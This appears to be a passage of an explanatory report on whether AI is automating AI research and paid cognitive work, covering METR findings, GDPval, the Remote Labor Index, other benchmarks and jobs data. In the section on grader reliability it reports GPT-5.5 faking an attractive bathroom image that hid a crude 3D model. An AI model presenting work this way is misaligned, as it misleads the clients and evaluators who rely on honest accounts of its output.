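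The amount of code produced is a more objective measure than opinion, but harder to interpret. Anthropic stated that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, but AI often writes longer code than a person would, so the true gain could be smaller. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

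### How well AI does research by itself

METR has also tested whether a model can come up with research ideas itself. According to METR's web page on its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning task. Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, implement and test the insights. But Mythos Preview judged ideas poorly, didn't test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions.

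These weaknesses are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because people there can choose the ideas and let AI carry them out. But they make a tenfold speed-up harder to believe. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, researchers would be ten times faster only if the parts they still did themselves had previously taken at most a tenth of their time. Choosing experiments and interpreting the results probably took more than that. Researchers may get around this limit, as the Anthropic employee who mentioned skipped experiments described, by thinking less carefully about each idea and testing more of them.

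A Superhuman AI Researcher would need the judgement that Mythos Preview lacked. The evidence that AI already speeds up research is therefore stronger than the evidence that it will soon be able to do research without people.

### Can faster researchers run out of compute?

An AI that writes an experiment in a minute may still have to wait a week for it to run. Cotra's formula allows for this only partly, because under it more labour always helps, even if compute is fixed. Economists also use formulas in which labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other, so extra labour eventually helps very little. The table shows how much faster research would go with faster researchers and fixed compute. The mild and severe cases are illustrations, not estimates.

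| Researchers work | Cotra's assumption | Mild bottleneck | Severe bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× faster | 3.2× | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| 100× faster | 10× | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| Infinitely fast | No limit | 5.7× | 2.0× |

If METR is right, the severe case is already wrong, because doubling overall progress through algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) makes a similar argument against economists who expected strong bottlenecks, though Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. The mild case fits most of what METR found, but even it would prevent research from ever going six times as fast without more compute.

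Some algorithms show their full advantage only in large training runs, as the transformer may have done. If much of the progress depends on such algorithms, AI can't find them just by running many small experiments. METR found no bottleneck, which Davidson regards as evidence against this, though Anthropic removed the details.

The feedback could also weaken if ideas get harder to find. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but the next one requires 1.5 times as much research. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes nine, then about seven, then five, and progress keeps accelerating. If each generation instead requires three times as much research as the last, the sequence is 12 months, then 18, then 27, so progress slows down even though AI still doubles the speed of research every time.

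Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Davidson became much more confident that better models produce much more research labour, but only slightly more confident that compute won't limit progress. He concludes that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

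A better algorithm helps researchers only after the company has trained a model with it, which also takes time. In August the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast acceleration.

### Would automated research carry over to other work?

An AI that could replace AI researchers might still be bad at other work, but the AI Futures Project expects it to catch up quickly. The middle of the group's range is a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028. If the chance of a SAR in 2027 were 80% (an invented figure), TED-AI would have to follow before the end of the year in more than 60% of the cases where a SAR appeared.

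There are good reasons to expect some carry-over to other fields. Automated researchers could find more efficient ways to learn, which would help in every field. They could also write practice tasks for accounting or law and build software in which models could practise using office programs. On METR's figures, AI's ability to operate a computer through its screen may be 6.6 doublings behind its ability to write software, or 26 months at four months per doubling. Research twice as fast would cut this to 13 months, and research five times as fast would cut it to about five months.

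That calculation works only if research is what limits progress on the skill. In many jobs, improving AI also requires information that nobody has written down, or feedback that takes a long time to arrive. A company can run thousands of training experiments in a month, but it needs three years to find out whether a sales strategy keeps customers that long. Simulating customers would be faster, but the answers would be only as accurate as the simulation. Lifland lists a shortage of suitable data as one reason his own dates are later than the model's. The model is built on the assumption that progress in data keeps up with progress in algorithms.

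METR's evidence doesn't settle how large this problem is, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and is uncertain how that progress relates to broader ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum. Kinniment and colleagues likewise warn in their November update on public models that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

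The forecasters disagree about the delay too. In August Halstead allowed for a gap of a few months to more than ten years between an Automated Coder and TED-AI, and gave a 25% chance that unforeseen obstacles would make the gap at least six months. If a SAR arrived in the second half of 2027, even a six-month delay would push TED-AI into 2028. TED-AI would therefore arrive before 2028 only if AI research went almost as fast as METR's figures allow and the results carried over to most other work within months.

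## How well does AI do paid cognitive work when tested?

Researchers can check how far AI's progress in software carries over to other jobs by giving it work that employers normally pay people to do. The results of two large tests of this kind, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, seem to contradict each other. In February 2026, the best model's work on GDPval was at least as good as an expert's in 74% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model completed only 4% of projects to a standard a client would accept.

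### GDPval compares single pieces of work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how OpenAI built its test:

1. Take the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US output.
2. In each sector, pick about five mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total. An occupation counts as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks are, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency.
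3. Recruit professionals from the resulting 44 occupations. They had 14 years of experience on average.
4. Have them write tasks based on their own work, and have other experts review each task several times.

This produced 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The published results come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation.

A task consists of a request and usually some files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns a finished spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

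Another expert in the same occupation then sees the request and ranks the AI's work against a professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. The AI's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Two equally good professionals would each score more than 50% against each other, because a tie counts for both. If they tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57%.

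In the first published results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models, at 47.6%. It did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate but scored 39%. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). An equally good professional would get 57%.

The best models of December 2026 would probably score higher still. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes a newer version of the test. In that version, an AI compares models with one another, so the results can't show how models compare with people.

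When the AI loses a comparison, its work may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, these experts preferred GPT-5's version. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ratings, 3% of the total, were for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of all comparisons, its work was bad or catastrophic on roughly 18% of tasks, including about 2% where it was catastrophic. The true figures could be higher, because nobody checked its wins for serious errors.

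### The Remote Labor Index tests whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on projects that freelancers had already finished. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The 240 projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200.

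In one project, the client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of an apartment. The freelancer has to return a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and realistic images of the redesigned bathroom.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

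In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It succeeded mostly on cheaper projects, so it earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 reached an automation rate of 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Part of the increase came from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

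AI's odds of success on these projects (accepted projects divided by rejected ones) rose about sevenfold between October 2025 and July 2026. If that trend continued, the automation rate would pass 50% around March 2027 and 90% around the end of 2027. But this calculation uses only two data points, and better equipment may not help as much again. Results for newer models would be a useful check, especially for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI advertises as the best in the world at operating a computer.

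### Why one model scored 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. There are several possible reasons for the difference.

Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average. Models do worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer and may rise slightly. Length therefore probably explains little of the gap between the two benchmarks.

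**Missing information.** This explains little of it either. Brand and Burnham point out that both tests give the model everything it needs.

**File formats.** GDPval mostly asks for documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index often asks for 3D models, videos and drawings. To check these, an agent has to open them in the right program and look at them, which current models do badly. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupt files in the agents' work, videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Most successes were in work that suits current models better, such as writing, collecting data from websites, generating images and coding interactive charts, though some were in audio editing.

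Clients judge a project as a whole, so they may reject it because one part is missing or bad. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the AI does each as well as a professional 74% of the time. If the parts are independent, it matches the professional on all ten only 5% of the time. This could account for the whole gap, but if it does, longer projects should fail more often than short ones, because they presumably have more parts.

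File formats therefore look like the main reason, and developers can partly fix this weakness. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them, it did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The low automation rate is strong evidence about architects and animators but weak evidence about lawyers, who rarely need to produce 3D models.

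### Banking, law and research

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests models on tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that take people about two hours on average. Brand and Burnham describe a task where the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under EU law. The model's folder also contains privacy laws from outside the EU and files about another client, so it has to work out what is relevant.

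The top score on Mercor's test was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and 73.5% for Opus 5.5, with margins of error of about five points. Mercor has revised the tasks since the first version, so the rise may not be entirely due to better models.

AI scores much lower on harder work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test models in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology, which they chose because they expect advanced AI to be most valuable there. The best model scored 12% when the test came out at the start of November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%.

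Those scores depend partly on the marking. In law and finance, the model gets no credit unless the whole answer is right, so a contract that met 19 of 20 requirements would score zero. All-or-nothing marking better reflects a client's needs if any mistake makes the contract unusable, but partial credit better shows how much work remains for a lawyer who will correct it. Safety filters also lower some models' totals by stopping them from attempting certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

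Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held the models to the standards they expect of colleagues and required them to gather context for themselves. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average. Hong found that even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard for an employee. The sample is tiny and comes from one organisation, but the tasks are unusually realistic.

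A broader test from the University of California, Berkeley in July 2026 covered more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026). AI agents completed only about one in four tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026).

### How much cognitive work do the tests cover?

Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, but the test samples only a little of what they do. The 220 tasks behind the published results correspond to 208 of the tasks listed in O\*NET, the database of US occupations, or about 1% of the total. Each occupation gets five tasks, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn. A score of 74% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work in these occupations, measured by hours or wages.

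The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring because it requires talking to a client, and project management because it requires a team. They also left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser, such as programming a website's back end.

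Even the work that remains is probably easier to hand to AI than most office work, because a client who hires a freelancer has already separated the project from the rest of the business and explained it to a stranger. Few managers do this for all the work their staff do in a week.

### What happens around the task

Most of these tests begin after somebody has decided what needs doing, which can be a difficult part of real jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

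Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this skill in tax work, using 50 sets of messy records and incomplete instructions. In one case, a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale was long delayed. A good adviser would have warned her without being asked.

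GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also exclude work with colleagues, such as persuading a reluctant manager, dividing up a project or noticing that two departments want incompatible things. Models get no feedback partway through a task either, which makes the tests harder in one respect, since a freelancer could show the client a draft.

The tests also leave out accountability. If an accountant files a false return, the client can complain, sue or hire somebody else, so the accountant has good reason to check the figures. When an AI does the work, a person or company still has to answer for its mistakes. A win rate also counts all losses equally, whether the AI chose an ugly font or recommended fraud. An employer might reasonably refuse to use an AI that was better than its staff on average but made a catastrophic mistake on 2% of tasks.

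Finally, each task starts without any knowledge from earlier work. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on a company's own software or on unwritten knowledge that employees pick up over time, such as which figures the finance director distrusts or why the last attempt at a project failed. Brand and Burnham therefore think that even very high scores would not show that AI could replace whole professions. They expect that people would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

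### Can the scores be trusted?

Human graders often disagree about the quality of professional work. On GDPval, two experts agree 71% of the time. Random mistakes by graders push scores towards the middle, which makes weak models look better and strong models look worse. Graders can also sometimes guess which work came from an AI. For example, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

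Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agree much more often, 94% of the time, but this is less impressive given that almost every project failed and many of the faults were obvious. They spent only about 11 minutes on each evaluation, so they could have missed hidden faults. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work improves.

AI graders are cheaper than human graders but can be badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its average matched human verdicts on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the bathroom, and a grader would have to open the 3D file to see that the model itself was crude. APEX-Agents also relies on an AI grader, but the risk is smaller because most answers are text and the grader checks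 them against a list of specific facts.

Developers can also train models for a particular test. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, and that test questions have turned up in training data. GDPval's 220 main tasks are public, and OpenAI both runs the test and sells models that are scored on it. However, in the first results OpenAI published, a competitor's model scored highest. The Remote Labor Index is better protected because 230 of its 240 projects are private. A developer could still train a model on similar projects, but if that taught the model to do freelance work in general, the higher score would reflect a real improvement.

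In October 2026 Epoch AI published reviews of several AI benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch verified one, found flaws in three, and lacked the information to judge four others. A single score is therefore weak evidence, and the evidence is much stronger when several differently designed tests support the same result.

### What AI work costs once somebody checks it

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 did GDPval tasks 90 times faster than experts and at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Those figures don't include the time and money needed for someone to read the result and redo the task if it isn't good enough.

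An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review the AI's attempt, at a cost of $86. If the expert tries the AI once and redoes the work whenever it fails, the expected time in minutes is

T = M + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

Here M is the time the AI takes and w is the chance that its work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the first two rows below. The other rows use the same formula but leave out the AI's time and cost, which were very small for GPT-5.

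| Chance that the AI's work is good enough | How much faster | How much cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12× | 1.18× |
| 74% | 1.9× | 2.0× |
| 100% | 3.7× | 4.2× |

Experts would have lost time and money by using GPT-4o. Even a perfect AI would make the work only about four times cheaper if an expert kept reviewing everything at the same speed. To save more, experts would have to review the work faster or trust the AI enough to skip some checks. The calculation also ignores the cost of mistakes the expert misses and the time people spend reviewing one another's work.

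AI can be expensive to use on large projects. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project. If it had spent the full $150 every time, AI fees would have come to about $950 per accepted project, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. Kan and colleagues note that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. But $950 is only 1.5 times the human price, well within the fivefold limit in the LEAP panel's definition of AGI. Quality is currently a bigger obstacle to meeting that definition than cost.

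### Does AI already do "most" cognitive tasks?

The answer varies greatly between occupations.

| Type of work | Evidence | What AI can probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Office work in government, retail and wholesale | The best models in the first GDPval results came close to experts | Most self-contained tasks |
| Banking, consulting and corporate law | 75.5% on APEX-Agents, but much lower scores on GDPx as a whole | Many two-hour tasks, but few of the hardest |
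| Research and graphics at Epoch AI | 65% on average, with no model at the employee standard | Useful drafts that a person has to finish |
| Architecture, 3D design, animation and other freelance projects | 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index | A minority of whole projects |
| Tutoring and project management | Excluded from the Remote Labor Index | Unknown from these tests |

Patwardhan and colleagues also found that results varied widely within GDPval, and every model did badly in some occupations. AI may therefore still lose most comparisons in some jobs despite the 74% average.

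If "most" means more than half of the clearly described, self-contained tasks in GDPval's 44 occupations, AI passed that threshold by February 2026. The LEAP panel's threshold applies to every mainly non-physical occupation, and the results in design alone show that AI is still far from it. AI is even further from TED-AI.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is harder to apply because it refers to most economically valuable work, and none of these tests measures what share of paid hours or wages AI could take over. A lawyer who gives every two-hour research task to AI may still spend most of the week meeting clients, negotiating and deciding what to research next.

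## What do jobs and productivity figures show so far?

If AI can do as much cognitive work as the tests suggest, its effects should also appear in national figures. Firms should be producing more, employing fewer office workers, or both. Neither effect is obvious yet. US output grew by an unremarkable 2.4% a year on average in the five years to 2025, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied US payroll records and found that employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%. (Their sample includes only firms that survived throughout, which tend to grow faster than average.)

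AI could have large effects on some workers that are too small to see in national totals. For example, suppose AI let every office worker get 5% more done. White-collar wages are about a quarter of world output, so output would rise by about 1.25%. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, which could easily be lost in normal variation. Researchers therefore look at groups that AI should affect first, such as young office workers and programmers.

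### Fewer jobs for young office workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

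Some details suggest that AI is a cause. The losses are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help them work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for the education of each occupation's workers, part of it opened before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

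Iscenko and Millet (2026) think it is a mistake to blame AI for the pattern in an earlier version of the data. Research that Karger and colleagues describe gives a good reason for doubt. It found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers, the firms that used it would probably have made bigger cuts. However, a firm that hasn't adopted AI might still stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon.

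*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among the graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Base pay has changed little in the ADP data, so the people losing income may mainly be those who never get the exposed jobs.

The shortfall across all white-collar work involves more jobs but is harder to attribute to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report on research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that compared US white-collar employment with its 2005 to 2019 growth path. The country has about 31.9 million such jobs instead of the expected 33.4 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million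 jobs. The researchers found that firms were hiring fewer people rather than laying off workers.

They also warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The timing supports this, because the best model in April 2023 was GPT-4, which was far too weak to have started the decline, though later models may have prolonged it.

Canadian figures also look worse for people seeking work than for people who already have it. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. But the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find a job. Both would happen if firms kept their staff but hired fewer new workers.

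French firms have adopted AI quickly, but only a minority have seen productivity gains so far. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Of the firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, and 31% of those users had seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all firms that size. Firms expect larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) still treats the overall effect on employment as uncertain, because higher productivity can also increase the demand for workers.

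### Twice as much code, but only 30% more releases

Programming should show the largest effects, since AI is best at it and programmers adopted it early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so slow purchasing or tight budgets can't explain the results.

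Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of the increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, and with coworkers who weren't using AI in the same month, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. This estimate may be too low, because the comparison misses any benefit that reached everyone at once. It may also be too high, because developers chose how much to use AI, and productive ones may have chosen to use it more.

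The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI came to review 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that obvious faults didn't become more common but doesn't show how useful the extra code was.

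In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at the later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

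| What they counted | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Some of the benefit could also be in software that companies write for their own use, which the data exclude.

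### Why speeding up half a job doesn't double output

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone. The whole job then gets faster by

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If coding takes half of a programmer's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the overall speedup S is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. A 40-hour week's work then takes 22 hours, 20 of which go to tasks other than coding, so even instant coding would only double the programmer's speed.

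| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Tenfold speed-up | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |
| 100% | 10× | No limit |

Extending AI's help from 80% to 95% of a job speeds up the worker more than extending it from half to 80%. Economic effects could therefore stay modest for years while AI improved steadily, then grow quickly as it learned the last few tasks.

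The formula assumes that people can spend the time they save on the rest of the job, which isn't true if one person writes code and another has to review it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and the human work that follows it are poor substitutes, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. (At zero, extra code would be useless without more human work.) If we assume, for illustration, that code and human work matter equally at one stage, this elasticity implies that doubling the code would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

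Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this kind of bottleneck to spread. They argue that the cost of doing measurable work is falling towards zero, while the cost of checking it falls much more slowly because checking takes human time. Firms might respond by checking less, as happened at the company He and colleagues studied. Catalini and colleagues consider this dangerous because hidden mistakes could build up. They also worry that firms that stop hiring juniors will later run short of experts to check AI's work. Their paper is theoretical, so it does not show how common either problem is.

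Whether faster work reduces jobs depends on how much demand grows. If programmers become 1.8 times faster and customers want the same amount of software, a firm needs about 44% fewer programmers. If cheaper software leads customers to want 1.8 times as much, the firm needs as many programmers as before.

### Missing abilities or slow adaptation?

The weak effects have two broad explanations. AI may still be unable to do the parts of jobs that matter most, such as deciding what to build or recognizing when an answer is wrong. Or firms may be using AI for much less than it can do, because managers, laws and habits change slowly.

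Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known case for slow adaptation. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, getting people to adopt those products, and making the slower changes to organisations and laws that bring most of the benefit. Progress at one stage doesn't automatically speed up the others. A new model can appear in a few months, but a hospital still has to test it, train staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes.

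Some researchers compare AI with electric motors. Early factories replaced a steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big improvements came decades later, once owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work and reorganised their staff. A company that gives its employees a chatbot and changes nothing else may likewise gain little.

People who expect faster adoption reply that an AI close to a full substitute for a worker would need much less reorganisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he described AI that a company could take on like a remote employee, able to read the firm's documents, use its existing software, join its calls and ask questions. Factories had to change to suit electric motors because the motors could do none of this. Companies already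 know how to take on remote staff and can do it in weeks.

The reply is strongest for ordinary office work and for new firms with no old procedures to change. It is weaker in medicine or law, where rules may require a licensed person however good the AI is. A firm would also have to trust the AI with its bank account and customer data. New employees earn that trust gradually, and a firm can sue or dismiss them.

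But results on whole projects show that today's AI is not close to a full substitute, so its slow adoption is weak evidence about how quickly firms would adopt one. The French survey also doesn't suggest that firms are reluctant to try AI, since two-thirds of them already use it. When Genre and Parpais asked what kept firms from using it more, 38% said the main obstacle was a lack of use cases. That answer fits both explanations, since AI may be unable to do the work, or nobody may have worked out how to use it.

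### Economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI

The working paper by Karger and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, separates forecasts of what AI will be able to do from forecasts of its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed a survey that took about eight hours. They gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030:

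- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

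On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%. An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The rapid scenario resembles AGI by 2030 but also requires capable robots, so its odds would probably be higher if it covered only cognitive work.

The next table shows the median forecasts of annual US growth, both overall and on the assumption that rapid progress happens.

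| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

One extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy about a fifth larger after 20 years. If AI progresses rapidly, economists also expect the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs.

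These effects are surprisingly mild for AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Economists pointed to slow adoption, shortages of infrastructure and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues also describe other economic models with very different results. One projects productivity growth of more than 18% a year after AGI, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects realistic near-term adoption to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year. Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect AGI relatively late, have put roughly even odds on explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

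Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it will arrive. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 and an economist who expects 2.5% growth may therefore disagree less about AI than they seem to. But only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and it closed before most of 2026's progress.

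### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different results in places where firms have little to reorganise or where AI suddenly improves.

| What to look at | If AI lacks important abilities | If firms adapt slowly |
|---|---|---|
| New firms that build their work around AI | They need almost as many people as older firms | They need far fewer people |
| People with unlimited AI and every reason to use it | Their gains soon level off | Their gains keep growing as they reorganise |
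| The months after a much better model comes out | Output jumps without any reorganisation | Output changes little at first |
| Human checks on AI's work | People often find serious mistakes | People rarely change anything |

Evidence on whether new models increase AI's effect on productivity is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that AI's effect on coding grew around the time of major model launches, which suggests that the limits of earlier models had been holding programmers back. A separate study by He and colleagues, at a single company, found no extra gain for AI users after any of three launches, but so few developers were still working without AI by then that the study could easily have missed one. Developers' output kept rising as they used AI more, which fits the idea that people adapt to it slowly. But adopting AI raised output by only about 12% in older parts of the company's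 code, compared with 44% in newer parts. The developers had the same tools and employer in both cases, so the difference probably has more to do with how well AI handles old code than with their willingness to use it.

Weak economic effects today don't refute a forecast about what AI will be able to do in 2028. He and colleagues' data end in April 2026 and the payroll data in June, so both mostly reflect models that companies have since replaced. AI that can do half of a job has a much smaller effect than AI that can do nearly all of it, so later effects can't be projected in a straight line from those of 2026. An AI company could also build TED-AI and use it for its own research before anyone else had access.

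Even in 2028, national growth figures may not show whether AI is progressing rapidly. If it is, economists' typical range for annual growth in 2025–2029 is 1.2% to 5.5%, which includes the 2.5% they expect overall.

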